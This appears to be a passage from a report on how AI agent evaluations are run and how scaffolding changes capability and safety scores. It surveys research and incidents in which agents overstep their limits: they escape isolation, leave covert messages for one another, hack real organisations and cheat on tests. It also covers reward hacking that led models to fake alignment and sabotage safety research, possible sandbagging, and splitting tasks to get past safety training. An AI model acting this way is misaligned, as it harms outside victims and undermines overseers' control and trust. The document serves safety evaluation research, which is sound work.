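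Anyone with a commercial coding agent can now attempt this kind of improvement. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) reports experiments in which Codex, Claude Code and Copilot rewrote other agents and beat the strongest published method on every benchmark. Runs with a $25 budget scored only 0.03 higher on average than runs with a $5 budget. On ALFWorld, the game of household chores, nearly every run with the plainest set-up removed the language model from the final agent, so a high score from such an agent is not evidence about the model it started with.

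### Agents that stop too early

An agent may also perform badly because it gives up. In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. The agent could learn the judge's taste only by submitting poems for scoring, and it was allowed a fixed number of scores. It used a smaller share of them when it was allowed more.

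Two changes together roughly doubled the agent's results at every budget. The researchers told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect results were possible, and gave it general advice on searching. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh agent took over with the previous agent's files and a summary. Just telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable raised its result from 0.133 to 0.412.

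Ordering the agent to keep working was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it claimed to have run out of useful ideas, although on average more than half of the budget remained. When the scaffold prevented the run from ending until the agent had used 95% of its budget, the agent used up the rest by retesting old prompts in large batches.

The experiment covered one unusual task with five judges, so the size of the gain may not carry over to hacking or software. The encouraging message was also true, whereas evaluators often don't know whether a task has a solution. A user can still tell the agent that it does.

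### Tuning scaffolds and keeping the best

Evaluators begin by fixing whatever obviously holds the model back. AISI's checklist for this work includes choosing a proper baseline, running a pilot study, correcting glaring failures and trying prompting methods that might help. The resulting score is a minimum, since someone with another idea might get the model to do better. In 2024 METR still expected substantial room for improvement after its own work had added only 8 points.

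Tuning can also inflate the score by overfitting the scaffold to the test tasks. Wang and colleagues criticise several published methods for using the same benchmark both to improve a scaffold and to report its final score. Wei and colleagues avoided this by improving their agent on 54 exercises and testing it on the other 36.

Running several scaffolds and keeping the best result protects against a poor choice of scaffold, but it favours lucky runs. If five scaffolds are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of about 5 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. Evaluators can remove this bias by running the best-scoring scaffold again on fresh tasks and using the new score.

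Evaluators also need to decide what "best" means. When Kim and colleagues compared the scaffolds from one search, one had the highest success rate on a single attempt, but another solved the most questions over 128 attempts. An evaluator concerned about an attacker who can retry would want the second scaffold, which a contest based on single attempts would have rejected.

### When a test budget is large enough

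Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has stopped. An evaluator who does this can estimate how much a user would gain by spending more on the same agent.

Evaluators should compare budgets that differ by a large factor, such as 32, before concluding that a curve is flat. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds 3 points, and the evaluator has 100 tasks with a success rate near 50%. Chance alone can move such a score by 5 points or more, so one doubling may appear to make no difference. A 32-fold increase is five doublings, which would add 15 points.

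Even a real plateau in performance applies only to the agent tested. METR's agents in 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but a later scaffold might have kept them working productively for longer. The agents in the poetry experiment stopped before using their whole budget, and their results improved once the scaffold started replacing them. Before accepting a plateau, an evaluator should check whether the agents ran out of budget, got stuck or quit.

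Some curves are still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford, as AISI's were on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. In that case the evaluator can at least match what a plausible attacker would spend. AISI uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. A lone criminal may be unable to run a complicated group of agents, while a state probably can. The conclusion then applies only to the attackers the evaluator considered, and such attackers can do more whenever prices fall or someone publishes a scaffold that less skilled people can use.

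### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for improvements that nobody has found yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and met a threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

It is hard to decide how wide the margin should be. Suppose a developer considers 50% on some test dangerous, and its model scores 30%. If later work adds 8 points, as METR's did, the model stays below the threshold at 38%, but a gain of 29 points, as on SWE-bench Verified, takes it to 59%. Neither gain is a proven maximum, but a developer who had tested with a plain scaffold would need the wider margin, while one who had already tried hard to improve the score could justify a narrower one.

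Anthropic's 10% rule allows for later gains in reliability by giving credit for tasks that the model rarely completes, but it gives none for tasks that the model never completes. Under this rule, the question about *Blow Out* would have counted as a failure with the old scaffold, even though a better second search was enough to answer it almost every time.

The margin must also cover any improvements that the developer or outsiders make to the model before the next test. Outsiders have the most freedom to improve it if someone steals its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Davidson and colleagues think a smaller margin may be enough if the developer watches how customers use the model and can cut off access. A developer who has published the weights can't do either. No margin covers the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in tests, because the evaluator would then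 measure the margin from a score that is too low.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Evaluators can try to predict the results of expensive experiments from cheaper ones. AISI considers elicitation experiments promising for this, since a model that people have worked hard to improve may show roughly what later models will do with less of that work.

Pimpale and colleagues tested several forecasting methods on past data. They adopted a two-step method that predicts a model's rating in human comparisons of chatbots from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. On six benchmarks, the method's typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. These benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning in single answers, so the error may be larger for agents. Using this method, they predicted that agents would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 with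 little elicitation and 87% with a lot. They warned that both figures could be too low because the forecast did not allow for growth in the computation used for each task.

A few attempts at each task can also help to predict the effect of making more. Wei and colleagues ran each exercise 12 times and used the formula

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where *n* is the number of runs, *c* is the number that succeeded, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. It gives the chance that *k* runs chosen at random include at least one success. If one run in 12 succeeded, the chance for six runs is 50%.

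The formula can't go beyond the number of runs the evaluator made, and a small number of runs often misses rare successes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 89% chance of failing all 12 runs, and the evaluator then can't tell it from a model that will never solve the task. Yet someone who makes 100 attempts with it has a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Publishing the test conditions

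Publishing the conditions of a test lets other people see what the evaluators left out, though it does not raise the score or set a limit on it. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety document for its o3 and o4-mini models allowed 12 attempts per task, and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30. Only two of the seven tried different limits on the number of steps. None tested whether the agent could improve its own instructions or scaffold, or gain from training on its own successes.

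A useful account therefore gives the version of the model, its scaffold and tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. It should also list the methods that did not help, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator tried a method and found no gain or never tried it. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results too, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed work.

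Evaluators may have good reason to keep some details private, because publishing a scaffold that is unusually good at breaking into networks would give it to attackers. They can still state its score and budget, so readers know that a better scaffold exists without learning how to build it.

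## Whether safe behaviour in conversation carries over to agents

A system's risk depends on both what it can do and what it tends to do. Developers commonly test behaviour by asking the bare model questions to see whether it refuses harmful requests, shows prejudice, repeats common falsehoods or flatters the user. Gringras (2026) points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that leading developers now use scaffolds when they test for dangerous abilities, but not when they measure the behaviour scores they publish with a new model. Those scores describe a model that answers questions, but customers may run it as an agent.

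### Why a safety score may not transfer

A scaffold can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A model might refuse the whole task if asked directly. But if one model call divides up the work and other calls do the parts, the prompts for those parts may not show what the work is for. Splitting can also help, because it may keep the model from seeing something that would have misled it, such as the user's strongly held opinion.

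Agents also spend much of their time reading tool results instead of a person's requests. In a conversation, the model mainly has to judge whether to do what the person asks. A request to tidy a mailbox is harmless, but an agent can still do harm while carrying it out, for example by deleting the wrong emails or following an instruction that a stranger has written in one of them. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still be bad at noticing these problems.

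A model that can't act looks safe because it fails before it can do harm. Suppose an agent gets far enough to do harm in a fraction *a* of its runs, and does harm in a fraction *h* of those. An evaluator will measure a harm rate of *ah*. If *a* is 5% and *h* is 40%, the rate is 2%. If better tools then raise *a* to 80% and better instructions halve *h* to 20%, the rate rises to 16%. The agent does harm eight times as often, even though it is half as likely to do harm in the runs where it gets far enough. An evaluator who knew only the 2% might have called the original agent safe, when it was mostly unable to do the work.

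### Four benchmarks under three scaffolds

Gringras tested whether safety scores survive a change of scaffold. Six models answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers:

- In a ReAct loop, the model could use a calculator, a notepad and a search of its own prompt.
- In a scaffold with a critic, a second call to the same model reviewed the answer for bias and errors, and the model could then revise it once.
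- In *map-reduce*, the model divided the question into sub-questions, answered each one separately, and then combined the results with the original question in view.

The questions came from four benchmarks: 800 on social bias, 817 on common misconceptions, 500 on sycophancy (here, agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed) and 500 on refusals. The model should refuse 125 of the refusal requests and answer the other 375, which only sound harmful.

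The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when responding directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences under 2 points as equivalent, and the ReAct loop and the critic both met this criterion. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, and a "safe" answer means something different in each. None concerns catastrophic misuse. Gringras left out weapons, hacking and deliberate deception by models, partly because such tests could reveal new ways to attack. A scaffold might affect those behaviours more or less than the ones measured, or in the opposite direction.

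The ReAct result is also weak evidence about agents. The model called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with usable logs. In the other three-quarters it answered without one, so it isn't surprising that the scores hardly changed. Even when the model did call one, it couldn't change anything outside the conversation.

### What splitting the questions removed

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce tended to lose the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions, 75 of which contained visible answer options, and found that only 8 of the 423 sub-questions the model then had to answer still contained any.

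Gringras tested how much this mattered by putting the options back into every sub-question for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of the points they had lost, but Meta's Llama 4 recovered none. Much of the drop on these questions therefore probably came from models answering an incomplete question, not from a greater willingness to give harmful answers. Gringras also told the models to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

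Changing the format of a question can shift a safety score by as much as changing the scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions both as multiple choice and as open questions:

| What the questions tested | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
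| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program read the multiple-choice answers, whereas a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of each difference may come from the scoring. The estimated difference for bias also fell from 16.2 points in an earlier post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, to 4.8 in the October version of the paper. Such a large revision is a reason to trust the direction of these differences more than their size.

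The refusal benchmark comes closest to testing whether splitting a harmful task gets it past a model. On average, map-reduce improved the score by 8.4 points. Some models had been refusing too many harmless requests, and map-reduce made them refuse less often. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 57.1% of the harmless requests when asked directly and 37.1% with map-reduce.

But Llama 4 also became more willing to answer harmful requests. It refused 94.4% of them when asked directly and 83.2% with map-reduce, so the share it failed to refuse tripled from 5.6% to 16.8%. The benchmark's overall score can hide this because it contains three harmless requests for every harmful one. If a scaffold lowered a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points for both kinds of request, the model's score would rise by 5 points. Someone worried about misuse would want to see the refusal rates for harmful and harmless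 requests separately.

### Opposite effects in different models

The averages also hide large differences between models. This table shows each model's share of safe answers when it answered directly, and how many points it gained or lost with each scaffold:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
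| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores, so they aren't comparable with the rest. Among the other five models, Llama 4 has the lowest score when it answers directly but the second highest with map-reduce. A developer who chose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 on their direct scores would pick DeepSeek, which did much worse with map-reduce.

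The models diverged most on sycophancy. With map-reduce, the share of questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while for Llama 4 it rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes nearly cancel out, and the average over five models moved by only 0.4 points.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Models sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into them. They resisted the user's view 25.4% of the time when they had copied such details and 39.7% when they hadn't. Opus copied them for about half the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter, so splitting the question may have protected Llama 4 from the user's influence more often. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the pattern doesn't show that the copied details caused the difference.

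The wording of a scaffold's instructions also affects accuracy. In a further experiment, all versions of a scaffold made the same four model calls, but some told the model much more forcefully to look for bias. The most forceful version lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias questions, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Most of the lost points came from questions that the passage clearly answered, where the models became more likely to say that the answer couldn't be determined. A developer may worry less about this kind of error than about prejudice, but the benchmark counts both as wrong. With mild instructions, the same four calls changed the bias scores by less than 4 points. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on the misconception questions.

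Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out of the results reduces the average loss with map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points. That doesn't rule out subtler effects on how the software treats the other models, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

### Safe, or merely unable

In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built working copies of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services, where agents could do damage, but only to imitation accounts. They wrote 44 office tasks for the agents to carry out. Twenty measured ordinary success, and the other 24 gave the agent an opportunity to do harm, for instance by sending confidential figures to an outsider or deleting emails it should have kept.

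The scoring separates careful agents from those that can't do the task. On a safety task, an agent that does nothing scores zero, one that causes harm scores below zero, and one that completes the task without causing harm scores close to 1. Li and colleagues report the share of runs below zero as the unsafe-action rate, and the share at 0.8 or above as the safe-completion rate. An agent with 0% on both hasn't shown that it is careful, because it may have avoided harm only by failing to do the task.

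They ran each model with and without added guidance, which consisted of instructions for using the services and a page of ten rules, five of them about safety. These are the results in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with the figure without guidance first:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe actions | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% → 63% | 0% → 23% | 0% → 50% |
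| GLM-5 | 3% → 60% | 0% → 23% | 1% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% → 58% | 4% → 10% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 56% | 0% → 13% | 1% → 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% → 53% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% → 39% | 0% → 23% | 0% → 26% |

Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 took no unsafe actions because it accomplished nothing. Depending on the model and harness, between 39% and 65% of unguided runs ended within three steps, often because the agent couldn't find the tools it had. With guidance, Opus completed more ordinary tasks than any other model in OpenClaw and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions.

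The guidance did not make the agents careless. GPT-5.4 could do some of the work unaided in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so its results there allow a fairer comparison. Its unsafe-action rate was 10% both with and without guidance, while its safe completions rose from 18% without guidance to 50% with it. It went from about one unsafe run for every two safe completions to one for every five, a change that the unsafe-action rate alone does not show.

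The two kinds of guidance may also have opposite effects on safety. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, instructions for using the services raised the unsafe-action rate from 1% to 21%, and adding the page of rules lowered it to 13%. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's harness, where the rate was 48% with the instructions alone and 33% with both. Only five of the eleven pairings of model and harness had enough runs to check for this. For Sonnet in OpenClaw, the rate was higher with the rules (13%) than without them (9%), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

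Safety rules can also backfire. In one task, a legal review prohibited amending a set of contracts until the client had been told. One of the added rules was to ignore instructions embedded in documents. Sonnet noticed the legal restriction but treated it as an embedded instruction and changed all five contracts.

A low rate of unsafe actions may reflect excessive caution instead of good judgement. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate in OpenClaw partly because it refused to work in 39 runs after reading a harmless warning from the imitation services. In Codex, it continued working after the same warning.

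Even the unguided agents had a command line, so this experiment compares poorly equipped agents with better equipped ones. A bare model, with no command line, would have done no harm in any run. Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke mistakes, and unsafe actions may be rarer in everyday work. They developed the guidance on the same tasks, so it may help less on new ones.

### The same model in different harnesses

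Inability doesn't explain every difference between harnesses. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary jobs in which some of the material they handled contained a harmful instruction. The researchers then measured how often the agent finished the user's job and how often the harmful instruction achieved its aim. Four models ran in all three harnesses, and the harmful instruction succeeded at these rates:

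| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as likely to carry out the harmful instruction in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It finished the user's job about equally often in both, 95.3% and 92.9% of the time, so task failure doesn't explain why it was safer in Nanobot. Part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's better safety record in Nanobot may come from getting less done, since it finished only 80.0% of the jobs there, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw.

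The safest model varied by harness. MiniMax M3 had the lowest rate in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 had the lowest in Nanobot. No harness was the safest for every model, either. A language model judged all the runs, and it agreed with automatic checks on harmful outcomes in 89.7% of a sample. Judging errors could therefore affect close comparisons, but they could not explain a gap as large as GLM-5.2's.

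Recognising a danger didn't always stop an agent from going ahead. MiniMax M3 pointed out a specific risk in 97.9% of its runs in OpenClaw, yet the harmful instruction succeeded in 31.2%. In at least 29% of runs, then, the model must have pointed out a risk and the harmful instruction still succeeded. A conversational test that asked the model to spot suspicious instructions could therefore give it an excellent score that was a poor guide to its actions.

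Bai and colleagues compared harnesses only with one another, not with a bare model. Their results show how much an agent's safety can vary while the model stays the same, but not how these agents compare with their models in conversation.

### Misbehaviour that conversation did not reveal

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks by finding ways to earn a high score without doing the work. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that this cheating led to wider misbehaviour, including pretending to share the developer's aims, sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious people. According to Gringras, safety training based on human feedback did not stop the misalignment from appearing when the models moved from chat to agentic tasks.

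This is the clearest reason to distrust a good score in conversation, because safety training of this kind can improve how a model behaves in chat tests without correcting its behaviour as an agent. But these models had learned to cheat before this training, so the work shows that such a gap can exist without establishing that most released models have one.

In September 2026, AISI found another kind of misbehaviour that a question-and-answer test could not have measured. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise before the model's release. Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise's permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the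 instructions to state the limits explicitly.

AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the figures don't show how often the released product would do this. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was a simulation. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The models differ in more than restraint. Completing such an attack takes skill, and GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it couldn't finish one. AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that its inclinations differ too. But even partial steps require some skill, so these results can't fully separate skill from inclination.

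Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a conversation, asking first would count as good behaviour, and a person could have said no. Here the result depended partly on the reply the test software was set up to give.

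### How much weight a bare score can bear

In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in safety outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This doesn't mean that a developer can ignore the scaffold, since a small average effect is compatible with one model losing 15 points and another gaining one. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to support a decision about release.

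A bare model's score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how safely an agent built from it will behave. The score is most likely to carry over when the scaffold passes the whole question to the model and gives it little power to act. For more capable agents, evaluators have to test each combination of model and scaffold, and count safe completions as well as unsafe actions.

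## When higher scores mean higher risk, and when they do not

Even accurate measures of an agent's abilities and tendencies aren't enough to predict how much harm it will do. An agent that is good at hacking does damage only if it can reach a real target, something prompts it to attack, and the target's defences fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) makes the same point about biology, where the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intent, access to equipment and materials, and the safeguards in place.

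### From a score to harm

Five things have to line up before an ability turns into serious harm, and better scaffolding affects some of them much more than others.

| Link | What it covers | What better scaffolding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Whether the system can do the work if nobody opposes it | Often raises it, sometimes by a lot |
| Access | The tools, passwords, materials and targets within reach | Can add digital tools, but not a laboratory or its supplies |
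| Intent or propensity | Whether a person wants the harm, or the system tends towards it | Leaves the person's intent alone, but can make the system's own behaviour better or worse |
| Defences | Filters on the model, monitoring, repaired software, human reviewers | Leaves the target's defences alone, but can help a request get past the model's filters |
| Scale | How many attempts people make, and how much damage each success does | Lets one person run many more attempts |

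Suppose people attempt an attack *N* times, the agent can do the work with probability *p* when nobody opposes it, and the defences fail with probability *q*. The expected number of successful attacks is *Npq*. With 1,000 attempts, a *p* of 2% and a *q* of 10%, the expected number is two. A scaffold that raises *p* to 20% increases it to 20. But defenders can use the same scaffold to find and repair faults in their systems, and if that lowers *q* to 1%, the expected number falls back to two.

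This treats the links as independent, which they often aren't. A more capable agent may attract more attackers, so *N* can rise along with *p*. One weak link can also limit what the others add. If an attacker needs both a working design and the manual skill to make it, and has a 5% chance of making it, even a perfect design tool can't raise the overall chance of success above 5%.

### ChatGPT agent

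In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which gave a model from the same family as its earlier o3 a web browser, a command line with limited network access, and connections to the user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it took the precaution because its previous models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

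OpenAI tested the product with its new tools before release, so the tests covered the new access. They showed added capability only in a fairly narrow kind of work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests, and found it about as good as o3 except on tasks that require many sources. On ten questions that depend mainly on a thorough literature search, this version answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

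During SecureBio's tests on two other sets of questions, ChatGPT agent apparently changed, and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running a long series of searches. It then scored below o3.

In computer security, OpenAI found little difference between ChatGPT Agent and o3, and kept the product below its High level. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, also describes the product's performance as similar to past models'. The model and its tools changed together, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement in literature search.

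### An espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

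The new part was the software around the model. The group had built a framework on Claude Code that connected the model to standard security tools, most of them freely available, and kept track of each attack over several days. Anthropic says the group's own development focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". So the scaffold made the whole system more capable without any change to the model, and the group used it against real victims. The scaffold also divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, which helped get them past Claude's safety training.

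The framework probably increased the scale of the operation too. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because the attackers had to check everything Claude claimed. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up.

Anthropic doesn't compare the campaign with its pre-release tests of Claude, so the report can't show that those tests had underrated the model. The group was also well funded and might have managed some of these intrusions without AI.

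### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than it uses for released products. Most of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

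The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and they used it to share discoveries, divide up the work and pool the computation of separate runs. OpenAI thinks this let them achieve far more than any one of them could have alone. The test was designed for isolated agents, so its score would not have measured what the connected group could do. The agents had gained both capability and access that nobody had authorized.

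The difficulty of the tasks seems to have contributed to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in therefore did not raise their scores.

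In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

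OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open, so these models did not have to break out of anything.

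PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes the company as saying that Claude used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords. The tests measured hacking ability, so the models had been asked to hack. The incidents therefore show unintended access and poor judgement, but little sign of an ability that the tests had missed.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, and changed its explanation. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude often called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this serious.

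Anthropic then built a simulation of the worst incident, which had involved Claude Mythos 5. That model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the new runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models are therefore not necessarily riskier, even when they have the same opportunity to do harm. But in every harmful run, the newer models' output described the environment as simulated, which was true this time, so their behaviour on real systems may differ.

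Anthropic had also run its tests without the filters that block hacking in its released products. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth, so the released products may be less dangerous than the incidents suggest.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, with seven models attacking two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

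Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such an action, compared with about 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Both rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

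In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on someone being alert.

The agents used the access AISI had given them in ways it had not foreseen, but none broke out of its isolated machines. AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not expected behaviour this severe, though the software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters.

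The report does not compare runs with and without the internet, so it can't show that the connection made the agents better at hacking. It is evidence about what they will do with the ability they have. Some of that evidence comes from unusual conditions, in which a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

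### Networks without defenders

All these cases suggest that a harmless-looking test result can hide a real danger. But tests can also make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in practice.

Simulated networks often have no defenders. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed AISI's second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. Both networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. AISI cautions that such results don't show how well the same abilities would work against defended systems.

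Active defenders could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the agent would avoid being stopped 19% of the time (0.95³²), and its 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 10% chance at each step, the success rate would fall to about 2%.

An attacker can make up for some of this by attacking more targets. At a 12% success rate, someone who attacked 30 separate networks would expect to get into three or four of them. The test may also have understated the agent's ability, since AISI found that scores would probably keep rising with token budgets larger than those it used. A test result can therefore overstate an agent's chance of success against a real company even when it understates the agent's ability.

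### Scores earned by cheating

An agent can also earn a score without doing the task the evaluator intended. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked in hacking tests at least sometimes tried to reach the goal by a shortcut that was outside the task or against its rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that were not the target. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

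An unnoticed shortcut inflates the score, just as answers copied from the web do. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and knows of no successful cheating in its published scores. But AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the agents about their cheating is not a reliable check, because the models AISI tested described it as wrong less than half the time.

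Removing cheating from a score makes it a better measure of the intended skill, but it can hide a different risk. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The model deserves no marks for the original task, but its attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems, and someone who saw only the corrected score would not know about it.

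### Novices in a laboratory

Biology provides the best direct evidence that a high score need not mean a large increase in risk. Models do very well on written tests. Chan and colleagues cite a virology troubleshooting test on which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help people with almost no experience do the work by hand.

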